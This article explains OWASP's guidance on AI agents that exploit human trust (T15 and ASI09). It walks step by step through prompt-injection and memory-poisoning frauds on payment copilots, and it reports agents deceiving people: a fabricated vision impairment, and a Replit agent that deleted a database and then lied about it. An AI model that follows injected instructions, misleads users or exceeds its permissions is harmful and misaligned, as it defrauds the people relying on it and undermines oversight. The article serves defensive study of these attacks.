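# OWASP's guidance on AI agents that exploit human trust (T15 and ASI09)

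## OWASP and the problem of misplaced trust in AI, 2023 to 2024

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. Since 2025 it has published guidance on AI agents, which are programs that use a language model (the technology behind ChatGPT) to plan and carry out steps with tools such as email, databases or payment systems. Most of that guidance concerns attacks on the agent and the systems around it, but two entries cover attacks that target the person using the agent. Human Manipulation (T15) appears in a 2025 threat list, and Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09) appears in a Top 10 that OWASP released in December 2025.

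Before OWASP turned to agents, its 2023 list of risks in language-model applications included an entry on people believing a model's output too readily. That entry is the nearest precursor of T15 and ASI09.

### How OWASP makes its guidance

OWASP started in December 2001 and became a US nonprofit corporation in 2004. Its volunteers run more than 275 projects that produce code, documentation or standards. Everything they make is free, and OWASP lists vendor neutrality among its values.

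OWASP's best-known product is the "Top 10", a list of the most serious security risks in one kind of software. The original dates from 2003 and covers web applications. OWASP describes it as an awareness document for developers, reflecting a broad consensus about which risks matter most. Many organisations treat it as a standard anyway, and OWASP warns them that it is "the bare minimum and just a starting point". It is hard to use as a standard partly because some risks have no simple test. Most forms of testing cannot find an insecure design, for example, and an auditor checking whether a company's monitoring works has to interview staff and look at how they handled past incidents. Misplaced trust is also hard to test for, because it depends on what a user believes.

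The lists have no legal force. OWASP is a private body, and its *Agentic AI* (2025), the threat document that contains T15, opens with a notice that nothing in it is legal advice. The document carries a Creative Commons licence, so anyone may copy or adapt it, even for profit, if they credit OWASP and share the result on the same terms.

OWASP's AI guidance comes from its GenAI Security Project. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that the project had passed 30,000 members on LinkedIn and had gained four corporate sponsors: F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo. Firms that sell security products therefore help fund the project that ranks security risks. There is no sign that a sponsor has bought a ranking, but the arrangement is a reason to check the evidence behind each entry as well as the number of experts who approved it.

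### From chatbot to agent

Suppose a clerk in an accounts department pastes an invoice into a chatbot and asks whether the total is right. The chatbot returns text. If the text is wrong, no money moves until the clerk opens the banking system and enters a payment.

Now suppose the company gives the software access to the mailbox, the supplier database and the payment system, and the clerk asks it to deal with the week's invoices. The software opens each email, reads the attached invoice, decides whether it matches the order and fills in a payment form. It is now an agent, with all three capabilities that OWASP says agents typically have. It plans (which invoice to open, what to compare it with), remembers (what it found two steps ago, or last month) and uses tools (the mailbox, the database, the payment form). The boundary is loose. OWASP notes that ordinary language-model applications can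 show some agency, and that agents range from tightly scripted workflows to systems in which the model decides everything as it goes. An agent that works beside a person, reading their files and advising them or acting for them, is often called a copilot.

The invoice assistant has a weakness that older accounting software lacked. A language model receives both its instructions and the invoice as text. An attacker can therefore send an invoice with a line in white letters on a white background that says the supplier has changed banks, gives a new account number and tells the assistant to report the change as verified. The clerk cannot see the line, but the model can read it and may treat it as an instruction. An attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads is called indirect prompt injection. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model.

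John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, gives an example in *Agentic Security* (2026) based on EchoLeak, a real exploit against Microsoft's Copilot. In his version, an attacker emails hidden instructions to a company. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot sends earlier messages and attachments to an outsider. The employee has done nothing careless, and the attacker does not need to persuade anyone because Copilot already has permission to read and send the material.

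The obvious defence is to keep a human in the loop, meaning that someone must review or approve the agent's action before it takes effect. OWASP gives the example of a diagnostic tool that makes recommendations but leaves the final decision to a doctor. In the accounts department, the assistant would prepare the payment and the clerk would approve it.

Requiring the clerk's approval blocks an attack in which the agent pays the money out by itself. It also makes the clerk a target, because the theft now depends on that approval. When deciding, the clerk may be looking at the assistant's summary: the invoice matches the order, the new bank details are verified, and payment is due today. The hidden line in the invoice can influence that summary as easily as the payment form.

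A careful clerk would phone the supplier, on a number already on file, before paying into a new account. Approving the payment on the strength of the summary is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's output without the checking that the stakes call for. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. *Artificial intelligence overreliance*, from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, gives as one reason that people may assume "the AI checked it" when it may have checked nothing.

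Anthropomorphism, which is treating a machine as if it had human understanding, feelings or good faith, makes over-reliance more likely. When a colleague says that bank details are verified, the listener can infer that somebody checked them and would be embarrassed to be wrong. The listener can't infer either of these things when the assistant says the same. But people also over-rely on tools they don't anthropomorphize, such as when they accept figures from a spreadsheet without checking them.

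### From "Overreliance" to "Misinformation"

OWASP's 2023 Top 10 for language-model applications ranked "Overreliance" ninth. OWASP wrote in *LLM09* that overreliance occurs when a model "produces erroneous information and provides it in an authoritative manner" and people or other systems trust it without confirmation. These errors are mostly hallucinations, which are fluent statements that the model has made up. OWASP listed security breaches, legal trouble and damage to reputation among the consequences.

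Four scenarios illustrated the entry. In one, a model plagiarises and its owner faces a copyright claim. In another, programmers accept insecure code because an assistant suggested it. In a third, a developer installs a malicious software package whose name the assistant had invented. The remaining scenario is the only one with an attacker who works on the model itself. A news organisation relies heavily on a model to write its articles, and someone feeds the model misleading material so that the organisation spreads disinformation. This is close to the later idea of attacking people through an AI system they trust, but OWASP gave the scenario only two sentences.

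The next edition of the list, for 2025, came out in November 2024. OWASP changed the ninth entry from over-reliance to "Misinformation", which moved the emphasis from users' trust to the false output itself. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* describes over-reliance as "a related issue" that makes false output more harmful.

The new version had better evidence because OWASP could now point to real incidents, such as the lawsuit Air Canada lost after its chatbot misinformed travellers, and the court filings that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. OWASP also wrote that chatbots can give an "illusion of understanding" on complex subjects and so mislead people about the chatbots' expertise. This is close to a description of anthropomorphism, though OWASP did not use the word.

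It no longer included the newsroom scenario, the only example in which someone steered the model's output to mislead the people relying on it. In one of its two attack scenarios, attackers test popular coding assistants to find which nonexistent packages they tend to recommend, then publish malicious packages under those names and wait for developers to install them. These attackers exploit mistakes the model makes without their involvement. In the other scenario, a medical chatbot gives patients poor advice, and OWASP notes that this harm can occur without an attacker.

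OWASP covered such attackers elsewhere in the same list, with prompt injection first and data poisoning, the corruption of the material a model learns from, fourth. Those entries start with what an attacker does to a model, while "Misinformation" starts with what happens when people believe a model that is wrong. The list had no separate entry for attacks that combine the two, such as the fraud on the accounts clerk, in which the attacker manipulates the model so that a particular person will believe a particular falsehood and act on it.

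The omission matters because a remedy for mistakes may do little against manipulation. In 2023 OWASP recommended comparing several responses to the same prompt and filtering out the inconsistent ones. This can catch a hallucination, since hallucinated details often change from one response to the next. But if the false account number comes from a hidden line in the invoice, every response may contain it, and their consistency will make it look correct. In the 2025 list OWASP recommended retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software gives the model documents from a trusted database. That helps as long as the documents are clean, but the agent guidance lists poisoned knowledge and indirect prompt injection among the risks of retrieval.

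Other advice carries over better. Checking output against an independent source, as with the telephone call to the supplier, works whether the falsehood is accidental or deliberate. In the 2025 list, OWASP also advised companies to train human reviewers against over-reliance, which implies that reviewers can trust AI too much, just as other users can.

OWASP (2026) published the third edition in early August 2026. "Misinformation" rose from ninth place to seventh, as shown in OWASP's chart in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Its definition also widened to cover output credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action, so other software, not just a person, may wrongly rely on the model.

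Misinformation rose in the ranking because the project changed its method. Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' judgment. For the 2026 edition, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and found 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, according to the security company ReversingLabs. The practitioners' vote made up three quarters of the final weight and the incidents one quarter, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, the largest gap of any entry.

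This is decent evidence that practitioners had underrated the harm from false output. It is much weaker evidence about deliberate manipulation of users, because an incident can count as misinformation without involving an attacker. The figures for prompt injection are also inconclusive. Ranked on incidents alone, it would have dropped out of the top ten, but OWASP kept it first, arguing that companies defend against it so heavily that few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if such attacks were rare. A payment fraud of the kind described above might not reach these databases if the company recorded it as a clerk's mistake.

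In this edition, OWASP also distinguished the scope of its lists. The language-model list covers models used as components of an application, and the agentic list covers models that act, using their own tools and memory. Invicti reports that OWASP considers neither list complete without the other.

### The Agentic Security Initiative

The agentic list comes from the Agentic Security Initiative, a group within the GenAI Security Project. The initiative's co-leads are Ron F. Del Rosario and Sotiropoulos, who also sits on the project's board and works at the security firm DeepCyber.AI. Sotiropoulos chaired the work on the agentic Top 10, and Keren Katz co-led it. Sotiropoulos names a core team of nine and says hundreds of others contributed.

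An expert review board of eleven gives additional oversight. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, list its members with their affiliations:

| Affiliation | Reviewers |
|---|---|
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Apostol Vassilev |
| Alan Turing Institute | Vasilios Mavroudis, Josh Collier |
| Microsoft | Peter Bryan, Dan Jones |
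| Amazon Web Services | Matt Saner |
| Cisco | Hyrum Anderson |
| Oracle | Egor Pushkin |
| Zenity | Michael Bargury |
| Institute for Ethical AI | Alejandro Saucedo |
| Writer on cybersecurity | Chris Hughes |

Six of the eleven work for companies that sell AI systems, cloud services or security products. They know how agents fail in practice, which is presumably why OWASP wanted them, but they also have a commercial interest in how the industry describes those failures. The consultation on the Top 10 was broader. Sotiropoulos mentions the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and Financial Conduct Authority, along with Airbus, JPMorgan, ABN AMRO and the pest-control company Rentokil, all of which are closer to being users than vendors.

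Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite companies' use of the guidance as a sign of its standing. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services refer to the threat list, and Nvidia draws on the threat-modelling guide. Nvidia's use is stronger evidence, since Microsoft and Amazon had staff on the review board.

The Initiative published its first document, the threat list *Agentic AI*, in February 2025. Later that year it published guides to threat modelling and to building secure agents, a report on the state of agentic security and governance, and a survey of the security products on sale. OWASP (2025) also lists FinBot, a deliberately vulnerable financial application for practising attacks. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications came out in December 2025, with a lightly revised version 1.1 of the threat list.

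In the threat list, OWASP separated two problems that the language-model lists had not clearly distinguished. The entry on "cascading hallucinations" covered false output that spreads through an agent's later steps, and referred back to "Overreliance" and "Misinformation". Another entry, T15, covered attackers who use an agent to mislead its user.

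## Human Manipulation in the 2025 threat list (T15)

The first version of the threat list had 15 entries, ending with T15, according to Iternal's *CISO Field Guide* (2026). In version 1.1, OWASP added entries on abuse of the protocols that connect agents (T16) and on compromised supply chains (T17). Version 1.1 appears to be current, since OWASP's *Resources Library* listed no newer version among its recent publications at the start of December 2026.

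### What the entry covers

OWASP observes that people who deal directly with an agent become less sceptical of it and rely on it more. Attackers can exploit this by making the agent mislead its user, who might then process a fraudulent payment, click on a phishing link or pass on misinformation without suspecting anything. OWASP calls this social engineering through AI. Social engineering means tricking people instead of breaking into machines.

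In T15 the user does the damage, whereas in most of the other threats the agent does it, for example by sending files to an outsider. The agent in T15 therefore needs no access to the payment system, so a company can't rule out the threat by giving its copilot read-only permissions.

OWASP groups its threats under six questions about the system under review, such as whether it relies on stored memory or uses tools. T15 comes under the fifth: "Does AI require human engagement to achieve its goals or function effectively?" The only other threat under that question is T10, which covers overwhelming the human reviewer. The question suits T10, which arises only where someone has to approve the agent's work, but it is a poor test for T15. A travel-booking agent that can book and pay unaided doesn't require human engagement, yet an attacker could still use it to send a customer to a phishing site.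 A developer who took the question literally could answer no and skip T15. It would be safer to ask whether anyone acts on what the agent tells them.

OWASP gives two hypothetical scenarios for T15. In one, an attacker compromises an assistant so that it tells the user to click on a link to a supposed security update. The link leads to a phishing site, and the attacker takes over the user's account. In the other, indirect prompt injection makes a business copilot replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and the user wires the money. OWASP cites no real incidents for T15, though it does elsewhere in the list, such as the destructive prompt that an attacker inserted into an update of Amazon's Q coding agent.

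### The invoice fraud step by step

OWASP tells the invoice scenario in two sentences. With some details filled in, it could run like this:

1. The attacker sends the accounts department a routine-looking email. Hidden text in it tells any AI system that reads it to give a certain account number whenever someone asks for a particular supplier's bank details.
2. A few days later a genuine invoice from that supplier falls due. The clerk asks the copilot where to send the money.
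3. The copilot searches the mailbox and the supplier records. It finds the supplier's real account number and also the attacker's email, and it follows the hidden instruction.
4. The copilot's answer contains the supplier's correct name, the correct amount and the attacker's account number.
5. The clerk types the number into the bank's website, passes the bank's security check and sends the payment.

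In ordinary invoice fraud, the criminal writes directly to the clerk and claims that the supplier has changed banks. The clerk can check the sender's address, and the claimed change is itself a warning sign. Here the clerk never sees the email or hears about a change. The clerk also started the exchange, so the answer isn't an unexpected request for money.

The bank's log shows an authorised employee logging in normally and paying a bill that the company owed. The log is accurate, because the clerk did send the payment, so there is no intrusion into the bank account to find. The theft may be discovered only when the supplier asks for its money. Under a different threat, identity spoofing (T9), OWASP describes an attacker who makes a copilot corrupt customer records under the user's identity. In that case, the log would wrongly attribute the copilot's changes to the user.

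The copilot's own log may not help much either. If it records only which tools the copilot used, it will show a search and an answer, which would look like normal use. An investigator would need the wording of the answer and the email that led to it. In its entry on untraceable actions (T8), OWASP warns that a company without a trace of the agent's actions can neither detect a compromise nor investigate it later.

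### Overwhelmed reviewers and deceptive agents

OWASP's example of T10 also involves payments. An agent handles employees' expense claims and refers some to human reviewers. An attacker uses prompt injection to send them thousands of low-priority requests, and the reviewers begin to approve everything, including large fraudulent payments. This is approval fatigue (OWASP calls it "decision fatigue"), the decline in attention that sets in when a person has too many actions to approve.

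Cutting the number of requests helps against T10, where the expense reviewers might have all the information they need but no time to read it. A rested reviewer with ten claims could catch the fraud. Cutting requests does little against T15. The accounts clerk may have a whole morning to make one payment, but looking longer at the copilot's answer won't reveal that the number is wrong. The clerk needs a source of information that the attacker doesn't control.

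T10 and T15 overlap. In one T10 scenario, the attacker tampers with the review screen to hide critical information, which is close to T15. In another, the attacker makes the system behave inconsistently so that people stop trusting it, which is the opposite of T15.

T7 covers misaligned and deceptive behaviour, which OWASP's threat table describes as arising "without direct malicious input", when an agent deceives someone because that helps it reach its goal. In one example, an agent misled a person, as in T15, but no attacker told it to. The agent had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it hired a person to solve the puzzle and falsely claimed to have a vision impairment.

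OWASP doesn't keep to this distinction. Its longer description of T7 includes attackers who use prompt injection, and so does its T7 example for copilots. In that example, an attacker makes the copilot email data to an outsider while it gives the user the ordinary inbox summary they asked for. The presence of an attacker therefore doesn't reliably separate T7 from T15.

The purpose of the deception separates them somewhat better. The inbox summary conceals something the copilot is doing, while the false account number gets the clerk to do something. The CAPTCHA case doesn't fit this distinction, since that lie also got a person to act. The distinction is still useful in practice, because security software can detect a copilot emailing data to an outsider but has no such action to detect when a copilot only answers a question with a wrong number.

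### The four controls in the threat table

OWASP lists four controls for T15. One is to monitor whether the agent's behaviour fits its role. This could catch the attack that OWASP describes under tool misuse (T2), in which a copilot searches a user's files for sensitive information and sends it to an attacker in a calendar invitation. It would probably miss the invoice fraud, because finding a supplier's bank details is part of the copilot's role and the copilot does so in the usual way.

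Restricting an agent's tools is generally a sound precaution, but removing a payment tool wouldn't help here because the clerk makes the payment. Removing the copilot's access to the mailbox would stop the attack, because the poisoned email could no longer reach it, but many companies want a copilot so that it can read email. A more promising rule would be to require that bank details come only from the company's supplier database, which the copilot could read but not change. Ordinary code would then have to insert the account number into the answer, since a model that has read the attacker's email could still write a different one. OWASP doesn't go into this detail under T15.

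Limiting the agent's ability to print links is a good defense in the phishing scenario. If the interface shows no links, or only links to the company's own sites, the attacker loses the easiest way to reach the user. The same limit blocks an attack that OWASP lists under goal manipulation (T6), in which the copilot hides confidential data in a link and the data leaks when the user clicks it. The limit doesn't block an account number, because that is plain text.

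The last control is to filter manipulated responses with guardrails (rules that software applies to the model's inputs or outputs), a moderation service or another model. Moderation services mostly look for harmful content such as threats or hate speech, so they are unlikely to flag a wrong bank account number. A second model has a better chance, depending on what information it gets. If it gets only the copilot's answer, it can't tell whether the account number is right. If it also gets the source emails, it may detect the hidden instruction, or it may follow it. If it has the supplier database, it can check the number against the supplier's record, though a few lines of ordinary code could do that more reliably.

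Two of the four controls could work against the invoice fraud, but only if the developer adds a comparison with a trusted record.

### Playbook 5

OWASP also groups its controls into six playbooks and assigns T10 and T15 to the fifth. That playbook's title refers to protecting the human in the loop and preventing "decision fatigue exploits", which describes T10 but not T15. The playbook lists 13 measures across three steps.

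Step 1 is preventive and has seven measures. Five of them manage the reviewers' workload:

- ranking the review queue by risk
- automating low-risk approvals
- limiting notifications
- capping how often the system may ask for approval
- spreading reviews across staff

These suit the expense fraud, where a cap on requests would directly block a flood of thousands. None of them would stop the invoice fraud, because the clerk isn't overloaded and the payment may never enter a review queue. The queue holds actions the agent proposes, but here the clerk acts on the agent's information.

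The sixth measure requires two agents to agree before an AI system changes its own goals. The seventh gives reviewers short AI-written explanations so they can decide faster. This is risky if the compromised copilot writes the explanations.

Step 2 is titled "Identify AI-Induced Human Manipulation", which is what T15 calls for, but both measures in the step concern the agent's goals. One checks for unintended shifts in behaviour by testing whether the agent's goals remain consistent, and the other counts how often the agent asks to change them. These could catch an injection that sets the copilot a new task, such as collecting passwords. In the invoice case, the attack does not change the copilot's task of finding a supplier's bank details. A very sensitive check might treat the hidden instruction as a new goal, but one that looks for drift over time could easily miss one false number in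 one answer.

Step 3 covers detection and records. It calls for logs that nobody can alter. If these included the copilot's answer and the email it had read, they could show after the fraud that the clerk was a victim and not an accomplice. The step also calls for real-time detection of anomalies in the AI system's decisions, but the invoice fraud might look entirely normal. The remaining two measures track cases in which people override the AI system, and high-risk decisions that change from refusal to approval in suspicious circumstances. Both depend on some disagreement between the person and the system, so neither would record anything here, because the clerk agrees with the copilot from the start.

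### Useful controls in other playbooks

Some of what Playbook 5 lacks is in Playbook 1, which OWASP assigns to goal manipulation, untraceable actions and deceptive behaviour (T6, T8 and T7). Both measures in Step 2 of Playbook 5 and all four in Step 3 appear word for word in the same steps of Playbook 1. But Step 3 of Playbook 1 also has a measure that the T15 playbook omits, which is to flag responses that "exhibit manipulation attempts or influence human decision-making in unintended ways". This is the only measure in any playbook that involves checking the agent's responses for manipulation of people.

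Playbook 1 also contains three of the four controls from T15's row in the threat table: monitoring, restricted tools and filtered responses. The fourth, a limit on links, appears in no playbook. This looks more like an editing slip than a decision that T15 doesn't need these controls. But a team that looked up T15 in OWASP's overview would go to Playbook 5 and might stop there, missing the controls in Playbook 1.

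The guidance that best fits the invoice fraud is in Playbook 2, which covers poisoned memory (T1) and cascading hallucinations (T5). OWASP advises companies there to limit the spread of information from unverified sources, so that an agent doesn't base decisions on "low-trust inputs". A copilot built on this principle would not let an unexpected email, which is a low-trust input, override the more trusted supplier database. OWASP also recommends checking new information against trusted sources, but mainly before the agent commits it to long-term memory.

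Playbook 3 requires explicit user approval before an agent uses a tool for a financial, medical or administrative function. But a clerk the copilot has already misled will give that approval.

In fairness, OWASP wrote the list for people who build and defend agents, such as developers, architects and security staff, and it tells them to combine the playbooks with broader security measures. A rule that clerks must phone suppliers about new bank details is a matter of accounting practice. But the clerk in this case doesn't know that the details are new, so the rule works only if the bank or the payment software warns that the company has never paid this account before.

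### Where OWASP applies T15

OWASP applies T15 to only one of the three example systems in the document, a company copilot. The other two are a set of smart-home security cameras and the expense-claims agent. One reason may be that T15 concerns agents in "direct interaction with human users", and people converse with a copilot more than with cameras or expense software.

However, people can be misled without a conversation. Hidden text in a receipt could make the expense agent describe a holiday as a client visit, and a reviewer who saw only that description might approve it. This could happen even with a single claim and an unhurried reviewer, so the T10 entry in OWASP's expense example doesn't cover it. A false "all clear" from the camera system could mislead a homeowner in a similar way. Teams often start from a worked example that resembles their own product, and nothing in the expense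 example would lead a team building expense software to consider T15.

### The 2025 guide for developers

OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications Guide 1.0*, published in July 2025, supplements the threat list with technical recommendations for developers. *Securing Agentic Applications V2* followed in November 2026 and covers topics such as access control, runtime protection and testing.

The 2025 guide sorts threats by the part of the agent they affect, according to *Securing the Autonomous Frontier*, a summary for security managers from SecurityCareers.help. The guide places T15 under the language model and T10 under orchestration, the software that controls the order of the agent's steps. The threat list had grouped T10 and T15 because both involve people. Moving T15 to the model makes sense for a developer, who can change the model's inputs and outputs but not the user's habits, though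 it also makes the user easier to overlook.

Two recommendations in SecurityCareers.help's summary are relevant to the invoice fraud. Developers should log the agent's reasoning steps and its interactions with human reviewers as well as its tool calls, which would give an investigator more evidence than a list of searches. They should also consider designs such as Google's CaMeL, which separate the part of the system that decides what to do from the part that handles untrusted data. With this separation, text in an email can't add a step to the copilot's plan, so it can't make the copilot forward files to a stranger. The protection is weaker when the harm comes from the data itself. If the plan is to find the supplier's account number in the mailbox and show it to the clerk, the copilot can follow the plan correctly and still show the attacker's number.

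## Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in the Top 10 of December 2025 (ASI09)

OWASP (2025) published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December as a shorter, more practical guide than the full threat list. Attacks on the user, previously one of 17 threats, became one of the ten entries, ASI09, with a broader definition.

### A wider definition than T15

OWASP defines the risk as the exploitation of human trust by "adversaries or misaligned designs" to influence decisions, extract sensitive information or steer outcomes "for malicious purposes". Chris Hughes, a member of its review board, quotes this wording in the newsletter Resilient Cyber. T15 was about attackers who use an agent to mislead its user, but ASI09 also covers products whose design exploits users' trust even without an attacker. For example, a shopping agent whose developer rewards it for sales might learn to tell customers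 that stock is running low when it isn't.

The last words of the definition don't fit this well, since a bad design can do harm without malicious intent. Velida's *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents* gives the example of a chat agent that answers questions about its owner's sleep, weight, food and exercise. The agent reports that sleep quality improved by 23% this month, and the owner skips a doctor's appointment. But the agent may have compared a 30-day month with a 28-day one, or made up a plausible number after a request for data failed. Velida considers accidental over-trust a bigger risk for such an agent than deliberate manipulation. Such over-trust is also very close to what OWASP called "Overreliance" in 2023.

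Others read ASI09 more narrowly. Microsoft summarises it as abuse of user trust and "authority bias", the tendency to defer to whoever seems to be in authority, and doesn't mention design. Sotiropoulos mentions only attackers in the one-sentence summary he uses in his slides. The choice of reading affects incident counts, because only the broad one includes a great many ordinary chatbot errors.

OWASP attributes people's trust in agents to "natural language fluency, emotional intelligence, and perceived expertise", and calls the combination anthropomorphism. The term fits perceived expertise poorly, because people can trust an agent's expertise without thinking of it as human. The accounts clerk may believe the copilot because it has read every invoice the company ever received, which no human colleague has done. A reminder that the copilot is a machine would do little to weaken that belief.

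### The boundary with rogue agents

The next entry, Rogue Agents (ASI10), covers malicious or compromised agents that depart from their intended function or authorised scope, whether or not anyone believes them. ASI09 instead concerns what a person wrongly believes, and it can apply even when the agent is working exactly as its developer intended.

Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI10 with an incident at Replit, a coding software company. Its agent invented a maintenance task and deleted a production database, which it could do without persuading anyone. According to Replit's chief executive, the agent then "hid it and lied about it". This deception looks more like ASI09, because false reports do harm only if somebody relies on them.

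So one incident can belong under both entries, much as deceptive agents (T7) overlapped with T15 in the threat list. Vendors' summaries add to the confusion. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* describes "misaligned agents" exploiting trust, whereas OWASP's wording is "misaligned designs", but an agent that sets out to deceive people is closer to ASI10.

### Four common forms, and a fifth

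PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09*, a security vendor's summary of the entry, lists common patterns of trust exploitation. One is insufficient explainability, where users can't see how the agent reached its answer, so they have to accept or reject it whole. If the copilot gives the clerk an account number without a source, the clerk can't tell where the number came from.

An agent asked to explain itself as a safeguard can give a plausible rationale that hides a harmful purpose, which is called fake explainability. An explanation helps the clerk only if it leads to something the clerk can check, such as the original invoice or the supplier's record. Otherwise, a fluent explanation from the same copilot makes the clerk more confident without providing any evidence.

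An attacker may not need to control the agent to get such a paragraph. Snyk's *Human-agent trust exploitation*, a training lesson from another security vendor, describes how busy reviewers stop reading recommendations closely and look for familiar signs of quality: the company's own jargon, references to past incidents, a cited policy, and a sensible note of caution. The attacker can write a support ticket or document that the agent will summarise into a recommendation with all of those signs, and the reviewer approves it because it looks like earlier good recommendations.

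In emotional manipulation, an agent uses a warm or sympathetic manner to persuade someone to reveal a secret or do something unsafe. For example, a hijacked support agent might tell a new employee that their account is about to lock, apologise for the trouble and offer to fix the problem if they type in their password.

Missing confirmation for sensitive actions differs from the other examples because the person trusts the agent with a task, but nobody persuades them to make a particular decision. A single prompt leads directly to an irreversible transfer, deletion or change of privileges because the developer left out a final check. A confirmation step would stop some of these accidents, but it would also make fake explainability more useful to an attacker.

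PointGuard AI adds a fifth pattern, "consent laundering" through read-only previews. Most people assume that looking at a preview changes nothing. If opening the preview pane triggers an action, the user triggers it while thinking they are still deciding. This exploits trust in the interface more than trust in the agent, and it works no matter how sceptical the user is of the agent's advice.

The attack scenarios apply these patterns to particular jobs. In the "helpful-assistant Trojan", a coding assistant offers a developer a convenient fix that contains something malicious. In "weaponized explainability", an agent uses a convincing rationale to win approval for a destructive action. Another scenario is an invoice fraud similar to the one in T15. PointGuard AI writes that these scenarios illustrate ASI09 "in production", but names no company where any of them happened.

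### The payment that the copilot had "verified"

In January 2026, Sotiropoulos presented a newer version of the payment fraud. A poisoned entry in a copilot's memory influences its verification of a supplier payment. The copilot tells a finance operator that the payment is safe because "policy requirements were verified", and the operator approves the fraudulent payment.

The memory is what makes this different from the invoice fraud in T15. Many agents save facts and summaries so that they can use them in later tasks. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which crafted text entered the long-term memory and affected its answers weeks later. Combined with the payment example, the fraud might go like this:

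1. The attacker emails the company a harmless-looking document about a supplier's "updated contact procedures". One line states that the finance team has confirmed the supplier's new bank account by telephone.
2. The copilot summarises the document and saves the supposed confirmation to its memory. Nobody loses any money, and the email disappears into an archive.
3. Three weeks later an invoice arrives with the attacker's account number on it. The company's policy requires a telephone confirmation before anyone pays into a new account.
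4. The copilot compares the invoice with the policy and searches its memory for a confirmation. It finds one.
5. The copilot reports that the payment meets the policy. The operator approves it.

In the T15 fraud, a hidden instruction made the copilot give out the wrong account number. Here the copilot applies the right policy to a false fact and reports the result, without any instruction to deceive. Software that scans the invoice for hidden commands will find none, because the invoice contains only an account number. A different document corrupted the memory three weeks earlier.

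Unlike the clerk, who didn't know that the bank details had changed, the operator may already know that the account is new. But the copilot has reported that someone made the call, so a warning from the bank would only repeat a concern that the operator thinks is settled.

This is the closest of Sotiropoulos's examples to fake explainability, although the copilot has not made up its false rationale to hide a plan. The operator would see no difference, but the distinction matters to an investigator, who has to find out who put the false confirmation into the memory and when.

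### Why the attack is hard to trace

PointGuard AI describes the agent in ASI09 as "an untraceable bad influence". The person performs the final action, which is the one the company's systems record. As in the T15 fraud, the log would be accurate and would list only an authorised employee.

Snyk extends the argument with an invented case in which nobody manipulates the agent. Maya, a senior security engineer, works with an agent that recommends changes to the company's defences. She checks its early recommendations against the raw data, finds them reliable and gradually stops checking. Late one Friday, the agent recommends switching off a data-protection rule for two hours to get a service running again, and she approves. The recommendation includes no step for switching the rule back on, so it stays off, and two weeks later several thousand customer records leak through a contractor's compromised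 laptop. Investigators find no malware or stolen credentials, only Maya's approval, which looks identical to those she gave after careful checks.

Maya's behaviour is understandable. Checking takes her twenty minutes every time, and skipping the check does her no harm until the agent is wrong. Her manager even praises her for getting faster. The story is fiction, but the gap it shows in ordinary audit logs is real. The logs record that a person approved something but not how they came to approve it.

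"Untraceable" is still too strong. If the company kept the copilot's answers and a history of its memory, with the source of each entry, an investigator could trace the false telephone confirmation back to the attacker's document. The investigator could not tell from any log how much the copilot's message affected the operator, who might have approved the payment anyway. An operator facing dismissal also has a motive to blame the copilot.

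### Few recorded cases match the entry

When OWASP launched the Top 10, Sotiropoulos and colleagues wrote that the entries responded to things that had already happened, and that polished explanations had "misled human operators into approving harmful actions". They named a real case or a demonstrated exploit for six of the ten entries, such as EchoLeak for hijacked goals, but none for ASI09, privilege abuse, insecure communication between agents or cascading failures. The ASI09 example in Sotiropoulos's January slides is also generic, although several neighbouring slides name a product.

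OWASP had more evidence by June 2026, when it released *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. The previous year's edition had listed plausible threats. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the new one lists published vulnerabilities, vendor advisories and breach reports for nearly every category. Some of that evidence is solid. For example, in March 2026 a compromised version of LiteLLM, a component of dozens of agent frameworks, was downloaded nearly 47,000 times in the three hours it was available.

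An ASI09 tag doesn't necessarily mean that an agent exploited someone's trust, though, because OWASP can assign several entries to the same incident. Its tracker on GitHub includes a vulnerability from February 2025 in Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. Instructions hidden in web content made Operator open pages where the user was logged in and expose private data. OWASP tagged the case with seven of the ten entries, including ASI09. The tag is understandable because the user had trusted Operator with those accounts, but Operator didn't persuade the user of anything false, and the user didn't approve a harmful action on its advice.

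A proposed addition to the tracker fits ASI09 even less well. In May 2026 a contributor, ppcvote (2026), suggested filing the Freysa case of November 2024 under ASI09 as well as ASI01. Freysa, an agent in a public game, controlled some cryptocurrency and had one rule, never to approve an outgoing transfer. Contestants tried to persuade it to break the rule, and one succeeded by redefining what its transfer function meant. A person deceived Freysa, which is the reverse of what ASI09 describes.

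Reports of successful attacks on organisations often involve AI in a different role from the one in ASI09, where the victim's own agent misleads them. Claw Times' *OWASP GenAI Exploit Roundup Q1 2026 Agent Security Taxonomy* summarises eight incidents that OWASP documented for the first months of 2026. In one, attackers breached Mexican government agencies, using Anthropic's Claude to automate reconnaissance and the development of exploits.

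Rolling Thunder Security's *Modern Phishing Strategies* (2026) describes the closest match, a ChatGPT flaw that researchers disclosed on 29 May. An attacker's text could make ChatGPT display phishing links and fake security alerts in its own interface. The links weren't labelled with their source, so users couldn't tell them from ChatGPT's own. The attacker could also display a QR code, which moves the victim to a phone, away from the browser's blocklist and the password manager's check on the site's address. This is almost exactly the phishing scenario in T15. It shows that such an attack was possible in a widely used product, but the report identifies no victims.

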